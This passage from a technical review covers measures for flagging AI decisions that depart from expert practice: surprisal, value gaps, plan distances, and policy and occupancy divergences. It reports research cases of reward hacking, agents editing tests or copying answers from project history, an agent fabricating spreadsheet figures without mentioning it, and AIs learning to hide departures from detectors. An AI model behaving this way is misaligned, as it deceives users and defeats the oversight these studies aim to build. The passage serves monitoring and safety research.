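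Hauskrecht and colleagues met the same problem in hospital records. Scores differed so much between kinds of order that a single threshold would have flagged orders of only a few kinds. They therefore set a separate threshold for each drug and test, so that each order was compared with others of its kind. Subtracting the entropy also adjusts for differences between patients, because experts may agree about a drug for one patient and disagree about it for the next.

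The expected surprisal has to be an average over experts' choices, not the AI's. If a flagging system averaged over the AI's choices, an AI that always took actions with a P_E of 1 in 10,000 would have an expected surprisal of 13.3 bits, and none of its decisions would stand out. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) analyses a related score in which one model supplies the choices to average over and another supplies the probabilities.

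The score in that analysis comes from *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023), a method for detecting AI-written text that also divides the difference by its standard deviation. Dividing makes sense for a passage of many words but can mislead for a single decision. Suppose 99 options share 99.5% of the probability equally and the last has 0.5%, about half as much as each of the others. Its excess is only 1.0 bit, but because the surprisals of the experts' choices hardly vary, it lies 14 standard deviations above the average. The 1% antibiotic in the table lies only 5.7 above, so dividing would make the harmless option look much stranger than the antibiotic. *When Less is More* (2026), also on detecting AI text, uses a version without the division, which is safer for single decisions.

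High entropy can mean that experts disagree, but it can also mean that the model has seen too few similar cases and so spreads its probabilities widely. In the second case, the correction hides departures where the model has the least data. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (2022) notes that ordinary surprisal does not explicitly capture confidence, and describes a measure proposed by Faraji and colleagues in 2018 that does. A flagging system needs some check on the model's confidence before it relies on the entropy.

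### The AI's probability compared with the expert's

Surprisal depends only on the expert model. The *probability ratio* also takes account of how strongly the AI favoured the action:

log₂ [P_AI(a|s) / P_E(a|s)]

Suppose two AI agents take the same action, to which the expert model gives a probability of 0.001. The first agent gave it a probability of 0.9, so the ratio of the agent's probability to the expert model's is 900, or 9.8 bits. This agent has a stable preference that experts don't share, and it will probably do the same thing next time. The second agent samples its actions at random and happened to draw one that it had also given a probability of 0.001, so the ratio is 1, or 0 bits. A reviewer may want to see that action too, so the ratio should be used alongside surprisal.

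The KL divergence is the average of the log ratio over all the AI's possible choices in a situation, so it measures the AI's policy rather than a single decision. *Three Conjectures on Unexpectedness* (2023) gives the formula.

Computing the ratio requires the AI's probabilities. For a program that searches, such as AlphaGo, each move's share of the search visits can serve as its probability. If an AI always takes its preferred action, P_AI is 1 and the ratio equals the surprisal, so it adds no information beyond the surprisal.

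### Doses and other quantities

A dose can take any value on a scale, and the probability of any exact value is close to zero. A simple alternative is to measure how far the AI's dose d lies from the experts' average, in units of their spread:

z = |d − mean(s)| / spread(s)

The mean and the spread should come from the doses experts would give to comparable patients. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) provides figures for a worked example. In its simulation, 19 intensive-care physicians prescribed fluid and a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) before and after seeing an AI's suggestion. The spread here is the average distance between a physician's initial dose and the group's average dose.

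| | Vasopressor (mcg/kg/min) | Fluid (ml/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Spread among physicians | 0.04 | 217 |
| Distance from final dose to a safe suggestion | 0.04 | 171 |
| Distance from final dose to an unsafe suggestion | 0.30 | 155 |
| Safe distance divided by spread | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Unsafe distance divided by spread | 7.5 | 0.7 |

For the vasopressor, the unsafe suggestions were 7.5 times as far away as physicians typically were from their own group's average, and almost any threshold would separate them from the safe ones. The measure fails for fluid because physicians differed so much from each other that neither kind of suggestion looks unusual. The unsafe fluid suggestions were even slightly closer than the safe ones to what physicians finally prescribed.

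The vasopressor result probably makes the method look better than it is. Nagendran and colleagues deliberately made the unsafe suggestions extreme, and a borderline one would score lower. The distances are also measured from each physician's final dose, which the suggestion may have influenced. A flagging system would measure from the average dose experts chose without the AI. The 0.04 figure is an average distance rather than a standard deviation. If the doses followed a bell curve, the standard deviation would be about 0.05, and the unsafe suggestions would lie 6 standard deviations away.

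The choice of comparable patients matters a lot, since a normal dose for an adult may be dangerous for a small child. In *Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions*, Nagata, Tsuji and colleagues (2021) built a separate model for each of 21 drugs from the patient's age, weight and dose. *Data-Driven Identification of Unusual Prescribing Behavior* ranks unusual prescribing in 6,500 practices in England by standard deviations from the mean. It adjusts for practice size by counting a drug's prescriptions as a share of all prescriptions for drugs of its class.

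An average can also be something that no expert would do. If half of drivers steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, the average steering angle points straight at it, and a car that followed that angle would have a z of zero. When experts cluster around several values, a designer can divide the scale into steps, treat each step as an option and score the decision by its surprisal. The steps should be large enough to matter in practice, because very fine ones make every value look improbable.

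### The value gap

None of these measures considers whether the unusual action might be better. Many AI systems estimate how good each action's result will be, written here as V(a|s), and the *value gap* compares the AI's choice with the expert's likely choice:

value gap = V(AI's choice|s) − V(expert's likely choice|s)

In Go, KataGo can supply both halves of the comparison, since a developer can run the human-trained network on KataGo's *Extra Networks* page alongside the main engine. Suppose it reviews two moves from different games, with values in points of the final score:

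| | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| Expert model's probability | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Surprisal | 13.3 bits | 13.3 bits |
| Entropy | 2.3 bits | 2.3 bits |
| Excess surprisal | 11.0 bits | 11.0 bits |
| AI's estimate after its own move | 5.0 points ahead | 5.0 points ahead |
| AI's estimate after the expert's likely move | 2.0 points ahead | 4.9 points ahead |
| Value gap | 3.0 points | 0.1 points |

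The expert model rates the two moves as equally strange, but Move B has little to justify it. Even if the AI is right, playing the expert's move would lose only a tenth of a point, and the AI's estimates could easily be off by more than that. If the AI has overlooked something that makes experts avoid Move B, playing it could lose much more. A small estimated advantage doesn't make a move wrong, though. Modern programs rate move 37 as about as good as the alternatives, so by their estimates it resembles Move B.

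Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, provide a way to weigh value against strangeness. They wanted programs that play well but still resemble people, so they rewarded a policy for its expected value and subtracted λ times its KL divergence from a model of human play. For fixed values, the policy that does best on this combined score is

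P_AI(a|s) ∝ P_E(a|s) × e^(V(a|s)/λ)

A larger λ keeps the program closer to human play. Suppose λ is 0.25 points, the expert's likely move has a probability of 0.5, and no other moves matter. The program would then play Move A about 97% of the time in the first position and Move B about 0.03% of the time in the second. With λ at 1 point, it would play even Move A only 0.4% of the time. The designer therefore has to decide how large a gap justifies a departure, and the choice of λ makes that decision explicit. Strong human players may make a similar trade-off. When Jacob and colleagues added search to Maia while keeping it close to Maia's own predictions, its accuracy at predicting the moves of players rated 1900 rose from 53.2% to 54.3%.

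The case for Move A is stronger, but it rests entirely on the AI's own estimate. If the AI misjudges a position, the same error can both lead it to choose the move and make the gap look large. Picking the highest of many estimates also tends to pick one that is too high. Suppose 200 moves are equally good and the AI's estimate of each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest estimate will be about 2.7 points too high on average, so a gap close to Move A's could appear when there is no real difference. Real errors are neither independent nor equal in size, but the bias is in the same direction.

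Even very strong programs make errors. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) recounts a study of Awari, a board game for which researchers had computed perfect play. Two leading programs that people had thought almost perfect chose a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time.

The units used to measure value also matter, because a gain of three points may decide a close game of Go but makes no difference to a player who is already 40 points ahead. McIlroy-Young and colleagues dealt with this in chess by converting the engine's score into a probability of winning, using records of how often players won from positions with that score. They counted a move as a blunder if it lowered that probability by at least 10 percentage points. A hospital could express the gap as a change in the chance of survival, though it would have no engine to check the estimate against.

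Unlikeliness and value together also help predict which moves people admire. For *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess*, Zaidi and Guerzhoy (2024) collected 820 moves that Lichess users had marked as brilliant and trained a classifier on search results from two engines, the strong Leela and the more human-like Maia. The classifier identified brilliant moves with 79% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Lowering Maia's evaluation of a move while leaving Leela's unchanged made the classifier slightly more likely to call the move brilliant. This evidence is about how moves look to people, and a move can look brilliant without being good.

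The reviewer should see the surprisal and the value gap as separate numbers. Subtracting the gap from the surprisal to get a single score could leave the AI's most confident errors unflagged.

### Text and code

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A long answer therefore has a high surprisal even when it is ordinary. For example, 100 tokens with a surprisal of 2 bits each add up to 200 bits. Averaging over the tokens removes the effect of length but leaves a more serious problem.

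*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) points out that different wordings of one idea, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for the same probability. Suppose 80% of doctors would stop a patient's heparin, a drug that prevents clots, and write this in eight equally common ways. The other 20% would continue it, and all write "continue heparin". Each way of saying "stop" then has a probability of 10%, half that of "continue heparin", although four times as many doctors would stop the drug.

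The solution is to add up the probabilities of all the wordings that express the same decision:

P_E(decision|s) = Σ P_E(wording|s)

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) uses a sum of this kind to measure how much probability synonyms take away from a listed answer. A long recommendation has too many possible wordings to list, but a developer can draw many answers from the expert model, group them by what they recommend and count each group. If none of 100 answers recommends what the AI did, the probability of that recommendation is likely to be below 3%, but showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 answers.

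Some decisions are similar without being the same. *Information Value* (2023) measures how predictable an utterance is by its distance from a set of plausible alternatives. *Towards a Similarity-adjusted Surprisal Theory* (2024) links that idea to surprisal by giving credit for likely alternatives that resemble the one chosen:

adjusted surprisal(a|s) = −log₂ Σ likeness(a, b) × P_E(b|s)

Likeness runs from 0 to 1, and every action has a likeness of 1 to itself. If an action has a probability of 0.001 but a likeness of 0.9 to another action with a probability of 0.6, its surprisal falls from 10.0 bits to 0.9. If all different actions have a likeness of 0, the formula gives ordinary surprisal. The adjusted version improved predictions of reading times on some datasets, but this is only indirect evidence that it would help with flagging. For flagging, likeness has to reflect consequences rather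 than wording, because "give 5 mg" and "give 50 mg" differ by only one character but the second dose is ten times larger.

The same problem occurs without any text. Hauskrecht and colleagues modelled each drug separately, so if a doctor replaced one drug with an equivalent, the system could raise a false alert that the first drug was missing. A model that predicted the type of treatment would have avoided this.

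For code, a developer can run the AI's program and the expert model's programs on the same inputs and compare the results and other behavior, such as which files each program changes or deletes. This keeps variable names and layout from affecting the score, though programs that agree on every test may still differ on other inputs. Token probabilities seem to be a poor guide to what programmers need to check. In an experiment with 30 programmers, *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) found that highlighting code that people were likely to edit helped more than highlighting improbable tokens.

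### Choosing a measure

1. Define the options by their consequences, such as a drug and a dose range, and merge wordings that lead to the same action.
2. For a quantity, use the distance from the experts' average divided by their spread. If experts cluster around more than one value, cut the scale into steps and treat them as separate options.
3. For separate options, use surprisal minus entropy if the expert model is calibrated. Use rank if only its ordering is reliable, and mismatch if it gives a single answer.
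4. Add the probability ratio if the AI reports its probabilities and doesn't always take its top choice. Add the value gap if it estimates values, but keep that number separate.
5. Score some real expert decisions that the model did not train on. If many of them score as high as the AI's apparent departures, the measure is mostly picking up ordinary disagreement or gaps in the records.

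## Comparing whole plans, workflows and policies

All of these measures score one decision at a time, so they can miss a plan that is strange only as a whole. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained a policy to control an automated car on a highway ramp in a traffic simulator. The policy was rewarded for raising the average speed of all the cars, as a stand-in for shortening everyone's journey. Highway traffic has to slow down to let a car merge, so the larger versions of the policy learned to stop on the ramp and never merge. This raised the average speed but left the car's passengers stuck. Human drivers often brake on ramps, and a driver who has stopped may well wait another second for a gap, so an expert model that scored each second separately might rate every one as normal.

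Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found a medical equivalent in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. A policy whose reward included the cost of insulin tended to give slightly less insulin than a reference policy. The two policies' doses looked similar at any one moment, but under the first policy the patients' typical glucose levels were far outside the healthy range.

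Adding up the scores for single steps catches some of these cases. Suppose doctors choose the lower of two doses 30% of the time, and an AI chooses it 20 times in a row. One low dose has a surprisal of 1.7 bits, which no sensible threshold would flag. The whole run has 34.7 bits, almost seven standard deviations above the average of 17.6 for 20 choices by doctors.

This calculation assumes that doctors choose afresh each time. If 30% of doctors always prefer the lower dose, such runs are common and the AI's run is unremarkable. The expert model therefore needs the earlier steps of the run as input. Even then, adding up the departures at each step won't flag the stopped car if a driver in that position would also wait each extra second. A designer has to compare the whole plan, or the situations it leads to, with experts' plans or the situations they lead to.

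### Distance from the expected plan

Explicable planning is a branch of robotics research that tries to make robots act as people expect. Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, use two models. One describes what the robot can do and what each action costs, and the other describes what a person believes about the robot. The expected plans are the cheapest ones that would reach the goal if the person's beliefs were true. There may be several, so the researchers measure the distance to the nearest one, and look for the plan π that minimizes

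cost(π) + distance(π, nearest expected plan)

They combine three distances. The *action distance* ignores order:

action distance = 1 − (number of actions in both plans) / (number of actions in either plan)

The *causal link distance* applies the same formula to pairs of consecutive actions where the first creates a condition that the second needs. The *state distance* compares the facts that are true after each step of the two plans and averages the differences. If one plan is longer, each of its extra steps counts as a complete mismatch.

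Their lane-change example shows why order matters. People expect a car to switch on its indicator and then cross into the next lane in three small moves. The odd plan makes the three moves first and then switches on the indicator. Both plans contain the same actions, so the action distance is 0. If a state consists only of the car's position and whether its indicator is on, the two plans' states differ completely after each of the first three actions and match after the fourth, which gives a state distance of 0.75.

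To find out what people expect, Kulkarni's team asked 20 licensed drivers how an automated car should behave, and dropped two questions on which they disagreed. The drivers also watched simulated plans and marked each action as expected or not. The team fitted a statistical model to these marks to predict the share of expected actions in a plan from the three distances. The model explained 90% of the variation in that share.

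Plans that match what people expect, called explicable plans, are often less efficient. In all 13 new driving problems, people rated the explicable plan above the most efficient one, but it was less efficient in seven. In a second test, a robot delivered drinks and electronic devices. All its explicable plans involving drinks were less efficient because it carried the drinks on separate trips.

Whether the extra cost is justified depends on why the plans differ. The lowest-cost delivery plan put a cup on the same tray as the electronics and did not account for the risk of a spill, so the people who expected separate trips were probably right. But Kulkarni and colleagues also describe a car that changes lanes with sharp, precisely calculated moves. These may be the best moves for a car that senses and steers better than a person, even if a passenger finds them reckless. The reviewer should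 therefore see a plan's distance and the cost it saves as separate numbers, as with surprisal and the value gap for single decisions.

An explicable planner removes a departure before anyone sees it, even if the departure was an improvement. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) describes the alternative, model reconciliation, which keeps the plan and explains it to change what the person expects. A flagging system also keeps the plan, but lets the reviewer decide whether to accept it. The driving study is indirect evidence for flagging because it measured what ordinary drivers expect of an automated car, which may differ from what an expert driver would do.

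The distance can also change late in a plan. Kulkarni and colleagues give the example of a car that turns left, parks, and only then switches on its left indicator, so everything looks normal until the last action. If the AI submits its whole plan before acting, the reviewer can judge it in time. Otherwise the system has to recalculate the distance after each step and may raise the flag too late.

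### Showing where two policies part

A reviewer can't see from a single distance where two policies differ or whether the difference matters. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, developed a method that picks out the most important disagreements between two AI agents and shows them as video clips. It works as follows:

1. Run one agent, the Leader, in a simulator. In each state, ask the other agent, the Disagreer, what it would do.
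2. When their choices differ, let the Disagreer act on its own for a few steps and record where it ends up. Then return to the point of disagreement and continue with the Leader.
3. After ten runs, swap the roles and repeat, because the Leader determines which states come up.
4. Score each disagreement by how much the two end states differ in value.
5. Show people the five highest-scoring disagreements, leaving out clips that overlap too much.

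The value of a state, V, is the sum of the two agents' own estimates, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The score is

importance = |V(Leader's end state) − V(Disagreer's end state)|

If two cars overtake a truck on different sides and end up in the same place, the importance of their disagreement is zero. This is an advantage over simply counting mismatches, which would include many harmless disagreements.

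But the formula can miss strong disagreements. Suppose each agent gives its own end state a value of 0.9 and the other's end state 0.2. The two agents' values for each end state add up to 1.1, so the importance is zero, although the agents disagree completely about which outcome is better. A reviewer should see cases like this, because an AI that is sure of a move that experts would consider terrible produces the same pattern. A designer could fix this by also reporting each agent's estimates separately.

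In the first of two user studies, 74 people compared agents playing Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. The three agents averaged about 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000 points. In all three pairings, participants who saw disagreement clips were significantly better at picking the stronger agent than those who saw separate highlights of each agent's most important moments.

The second study tested whether 45 people could tell how two simulated drivers differed, such as which one gave more priority to keeping its distance. Disagreement clips worked significantly better than highlights for one pair of drivers, mostly because the highlights of one driver happened to show it only in the bottom lane. For another pair, the disagreement clips did worse on one question, though possibly by chance. Participants had no clear preference between the methods, and neither study found a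 significant difference in confidence.

Both policies in these studies were AI agents, so the studies are indirect evidence about comparing an AI with a human. A developer could adapt the method by making the AI the Leader and an expert model the Disagreer. The simulator would have to return to an earlier state, which is easy in a game but not with a patient. The expert model would also have to predict several steps in a row, and its errors could build up. A model that only imitates experts also has no estimate of V. If the developer used the AI's estimate alone, the AI's misjudgment would make its own choice look good, which is the same problem the value gap has.

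### Scoring a policy against a trusted one

Before deploying a new policy, a developer may want to know whether the policy as a whole is acceptable. Pan and colleagues built Polynomaly to test how well detectors can judge this. They trained policies of different sizes on flawed rewards in simulations of traffic and of a government's response to COVID. Some of the policies showed *reward hacking*: they scored well on the flawed reward but did badly at the intended task. One of the researchers labelled each policy acceptable or problematic based on how well it did the intended task, and left out unclear cases. A detector receives one trusted policy, known to be acceptable but not the best possible, and must score the others.

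Their detectors run the unknown policy and compare it with the trusted policy at regular intervals. If P and Q are the two policies' probabilities for each action in the same state, and M is the average of P and Q, then the *Jensen-Shannon divergence* is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

It stays finite when one policy does something the other never does, unlike the ordinary KL divergence. The Hellinger distance is an alternative based on the square roots of the probabilities. A detector then takes either the mean of these distances over a run or their range (the largest minus the smallest).

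Pan and colleagues report the results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen problematic policy gets a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 50%.

| Task and flaw in the reward | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights on the goals | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
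| Merging, speed measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed rewarded instead of journey time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Highway bottleneck, wrong weights on the goals | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

The mean Jensen-Shannon distance did well on the bottleneck task, slightly worse than guessing on COVID, and close to guessing on the task that produced the car stuck on the ramp. The range did much better on the last two, perhaps because the policies differed a lot at a few moments and the mean diluted this. But it did worse on the other three tasks, so a developer would have to know the kind of failure in advance to choose the right detector.

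The samples were also very small. The detector correctly ordered 24 of 27 pairs of policies for the bottleneck figure and 19 of 42 for the COVID figure. Labelling one policy differently could have changed either result considerably.

The trusted policy was a small or medium-sized AI model, not a human or a model of one. The traffic simulator included a standard model of human driving, but only to control the surrounding cars. Polynomaly is therefore indirect evidence about comparing an AI with an expert, and is now mostly of historical interest.

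### Comparing the situations that policies reach

Laidlaw and colleagues improved on the comparison of action probabilities, in largely the same simulations, by comparing *occupancy measures* instead. A policy's occupancy measure, μ(s, a), is the share of time it spends in situation s taking action a, with later steps counting for less. A car that never merges has an unusual occupancy measure because it spends so long stopped on the ramp, even if each second of waiting is normal.

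They recommend the χ² (chi-squared) divergence for this comparison:

χ² = Σ μ_AI(s, a)² / μ_ref(s, a) − 1

Suppose cars that follow the reference policy spend 0.1% of their time stopped on the ramp, and the AI's car spends 20%. If all other time counts as one category, χ² is about 40, while the KL divergence is only 1.3 bits. The χ² measure grows much faster than the KL divergence when the AI spends time in situations the reference policy almost never reaches.

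Laidlaw and colleagues used these distances to hold a policy close to the reference while training it on a flawed reward. The table gives the median result on the true goal at the best setting of each χ² constraint. Higher numbers (closer to zero) are better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the reference policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
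| Flawed reward, no constraint | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Flawed reward, actions kept close | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Flawed reward, occupancy kept close | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The glucose result shows the clearest benefit. Keeping the actions close left patients no better off than under the reference policy, while keeping the occupancy close did nearly as well as training on the true reward. The traffic reference policy was based on a common model of human driving, so it is nearer to an expert model than Polynomaly's trusted policies were. But the experiment tested the distance as a constraint on training, not as a way to sort finished policies, so it gives no AUROC to compare with Pan's.

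No one can calculate occupancy measures exactly in a complex task. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which policy a situation and action came from, and used its output to estimate the ratio of the two policies' occupancy measures. A hospital could similarly train a classifier on its doctors' records and an AI's records, then review the cases that the classifier most confidently assigned to the AI. The two sets of patients would have to be comparable. If the AI treated the sickest patients, the classifier would separate the records by how ill the patients were rather than by what the AI did.

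Even a good distance measure can't show whether a policy is better or worse than the one it departs from. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested this in four small grid worlds. In each, they compared a safe reference policy, a policy that exploited a flaw in the reward, and a policy trained on the true goal. They scored each policy by its flawed reward minus λ times its distance from the reference, and looked for any λ that would rank the policy trained on the true goal first.

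Often no λ made the good policy score highest. Suppose the reference earns 10, the good policy earns 20 at a distance of 2, and the exploiting policy earns 40 at a distance of 3. The good policy beats the reference only if λ is below 5, but it beats the exploiting policy only if λ is above 20. With one way of turning the learned values into policies, three of the four grid worlds had no suitable λ in any of the ten training runs, while the fourth had one in every run. With another, a suitable λ existed in at most 60% of the runs in any grid world.

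Opryshko and colleagues propose a method that predicts how the policy would change if it learned from new experience, and rejects the experience if, by the agent's current estimate, the change would worsen its results. In all seven of their tasks, the method performed nearly as well as training on the true goal. But it depends on early training data without reward hacking, and it can't reject flawed behavior that already scores well under the agent's estimate.

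### How agents and people do the same office work

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) compared the clicks, commands and files recorded as language-model agents and people did the same 16 computer tasks in data analysis, engineering, administration, writing and design. They hired three qualified professionals for each task, which gave 48 human records, and ran four agent set-ups, which gave 64 more.

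A person's record averaged 981 actions even after the researchers merged keystrokes, while an agent's averaged about 34, so comparing single actions would have been useless. Their software cut each record where the screen changed sharply, and a language model joined pieces with the same purpose and described the goal of each resulting piece. The result is a *workflow*, a list of steps such as "clean the data" or "make the slides", each divided into smaller steps. A language model then matched the steps of two workflows, and the researchers corrected the matches by hand.

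The main result is that human and agent workflows shared 83.0% of their steps, and the matched steps were in the same order 99.8% of the time. The paper's appendix separates the groups:

| Workflows compared | Steps matched |
|---|---|
| Two people | 83.5% |
| Two agents | 70.2% |
| A person and an agent, all pairs | 74.6% |
| A person working without AI and an agent that finished the task | 84.4% |

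Two people doing the same task also differed on about one step in six. A flagging system should subtract this ordinary disagreement, just as it would subtract entropy for a single decision. By this standard, the agents that finished the task were no more unusual than another person.

One level further down, the workflows of agents and people looked very different. Agents wrote code for nearly everything, including slides and logos, while people used a range of visual tools. Agents' smaller steps matched 34.9% of the steps taken by people who also used code, but only 7.1% of those taken by people who didn't. A system that compared workflows at this level would flag almost everything an agent did, mostly because of the tools the agent chose.

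The broad comparison would miss some of the worst errors. One agent couldn't read the numbers in scanned bills, so it made up plausible ones and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning it. Another had trouble reading the company reports the user supplied, so it searched for reports online instead. Wang and colleagues found that agents rarely mention such changes, so the automatic description of a step often repeats the user's instruction. The step that invented the numbers would then be described as "extract data from the bills", which matches what a person would do. To catch this, the system has to check the step's inputs and results, for example by tracing the numbers back to the bills.

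The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than people's, though they took 88.3% less time on tasks that both completed. Agents have improved greatly since then, so these figures are weak evidence of current quality, but choosing the level of comparison is still a problem.

Wang and colleagues also found that using people as the standard is difficult because about a quarter of the human workflows involved AI tools. People who used AI for one step still matched 76.8% of the steps of people who worked without it. Those who handed over the whole task matched only 40.3%, because they spent their time reviewing and debugging. A company that wants to model how experts work without AI should record which tools they used.

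### Finding what one group does more often

Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, present a tool for finding unusual behavior in thousands of agent actions without a list of what to look for. It needs at least two groups of runs, such as runs by different models. A language model first summarizes what each action did and why, leaving out details such as file names. The tool turns the summaries into points on a map, with similar actions close together, and calculates how densely each group fills each part of it. For group g at point p, it computes

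difference = density of g at p − average density of the other groups at p

Reviewers look first at actions where this difference is large. The tool also favours actions far from those already reviewed, so that they don't keep seeing similar ones.

Zhong and colleagues tried it on three sets of agent runs, with more than 63,000 actions in total. In Commit0, a test in which agents rewrite missing code, the researchers found that agents could recover the original code from the project's saved history. After the test's maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models also lost points. The other two sets contained known problems. In ImpossibleBench, where the coding tasks can't be solved honestly, agents edited the tests meant to check their work. In SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, the model iQuest-Coder looked up the fixes in the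 project history.

The table shows how many actions a reviewer would have to examine, on average, to reach the first confirmed case:

| | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | iQuest on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups compared | Different models | GPT-5 on impossible and ordinary tasks | Different models |
| Full method | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |
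| Saving over random order | 6-fold | 23-fold | 10-fold |

The saving is large, but much of it doesn't come from comparing groups. On Commit0 and SWE-bench, looking first at the most common kinds of action did almost as well. Having a comparison group gave a clear benefit only on ImpossibleBench.

The results are evidence that comparing groups can save a reviewer time, but they don't test departures from human practice, because humans were never the comparison group. The researchers did the reviewing themselves, and fixed rules decided which actions counted as confirmed cases in the measurements.

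Including a human group might fix one of the tool's weaknesses. If every model cheats equally often, comparing models won't reveal it, but comparing them with honest programmers could. However, Wang's results suggest that the map might mostly show differences in the tools that humans and agents use. Summarizing each action by its purpose would remove some of these differences, but it might also remove the details that show an agent has invented its data.

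Reading a project's history is also an example of an ordinary step that can be taken for an unusual purpose. Programmers do it every day, so an expert model would probably rate it as normal. When Zhong and colleagues showed such an action to Claude Opus 4.6, it labeled the action "a routine investigation step" and identified the problem only after reading a report that described it. Reading the history becomes suspicious when the agent then copies the answer it was supposed to work out.

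### Training against the detector

A developer who can measure departure may want to train the AI to score lower on it. Pan and colleagues warn that this training will optimize the policy against the detector, so the detector has to withstand attempts to fool it. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because training strengthens whatever behavior raises the reward. If hiding a departure is easier than giving it up, the AI can learn to hide it.

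Laidlaw's glucose simulation shows how this could happen. A policy can keep its doses close to the reference and still save insulin by giving slightly less each time. A penalty on the difference between doses would not prevent this, and the flags would stop while patients' glucose levels moved out of the healthy range. Measuring occupancy prevents it, but the classifier that estimates occupancy can go out of date as the policy changes, so Laidlaw and colleagues kept retraining it alongside the policy.

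A detector that reads an agent's stated reasons has a similar weakness. Zhong and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that penalizing suspicious reasoning may remove the bad intention from the text but not from the agent's behavior. An agent trained to present expected plans could likewise learn to describe one plan and carry out another, so a reviewer needs a record of its actions as well as its stated plan.

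The same pressure can arise without any training on the flags. If a developer tests 50 versions of an AI and releases the one with the fewest flags, the choice favours versions whose departures the detector misses, as well as versions that behave like experts. Developers can guard against this by keeping a second detector, built on a different measure, out of both training and selection. If the first detector's flags fall sharply while the second's don't, the AI has probably learned to avoid the first detector's flags rather than to act more like an expert.

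## Situations the expert model has never seen

Every measure so far depends on the expert model's prediction, which is least reliable in situations for which the model has no records. A reviewer often needs a flag most in these situations, because they may be new to the AI too.

A cautious model with little data spreads its probability widely, which can hide a departure. Suppose a patient has a disease that appears nowhere in the hospital's records, and the model gives each of 20 treatments a probability of 5%. Every treatment then has a surprisal of 4.3 bits and an excess surprisal of zero. A system with a threshold of 6 bits would not flag the AI's choice, even if any specialist would know the treatment was fatal.

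*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proved that an AI pursuing a goal can exploit this caution. The paper studied a method of training AI systems, but that method uses the same comparison with a model of human behavior as flagging does.

### Close to the imitator, far from the human

Developers of language models such as ChatGPT train them to earn a reward while keeping them close to a model that imitates human text, a method called *KL regularization*. A developer can subtract a penalty for the KL divergence from the reward, as Jacob and colleagues did, or cap the divergence over a whole run of actions. Capping the AI's divergence from the imitator does not limit how far it can depart from the human.

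Cohen and colleagues prove this with a coin example. Suppose a human always chooses tails, but the imitator allows for uncertainty by giving heads a 1% probability. The human's divergence from the imitator is log₂(1/0.99), or 0.0145 bits, which is excellent by the usual training standard. If the AI then copies the imitator exactly, its divergence from the imitator is zero, but its divergence from the human is infinite, because it sometimes chooses heads and the human never does. If heads stands for a disastrous action, even a cap of zero on divergence from the imitator doesn't rule it out.

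Replacing the KL divergence with another measure can make things worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Cohen and colleagues show that if a developer caps this distance instead, only the actions that are best for the AI's goal become more likely. When the goal is flawed, those may be the wrong actions, even if the imitator is a perfect copy of the human. A cap on the KL divergence at least excludes any action to which the imitator gives a probability of zero.

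Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, is a related way to limit departures. The AI ranks the imitator's possible actions by how well they serve its goal, then picks at random from the top share q, weighted by the imitator's probabilities. The AI is never more than 1/q times as likely as the imitator to take a given action. If q is 1% and the imitator takes an action once in a million times, the AI takes it at most once in 10,000 times. But if the imitator wrongly gives a disastrous action a probability of 1%, and that action ranks highest, the AI will take it every time.

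### What a simple new event allows

The main theorem in the 2024 paper puts a number on how much room the imitator leaves. It concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computer program that could have produced the human's actions. Each program starts with a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, then gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts. Suppose this imitator has learned from a long record of safe human actions, and an event E then happens for the first time. The proof has five steps:

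1. Take any program that might describe the human. Write a variant that behaves identically until E happens, and from then on searches for actions that nearly maximize the AI's goal.
2. The variant needs extra code to describe E, the goal and a number that determines when the search can stop, plus a fixed amount for the search itself. Call the total Δ bits.
3. The variant's starting weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
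4. Until E happens, the two programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data can change the ratio of their weights.
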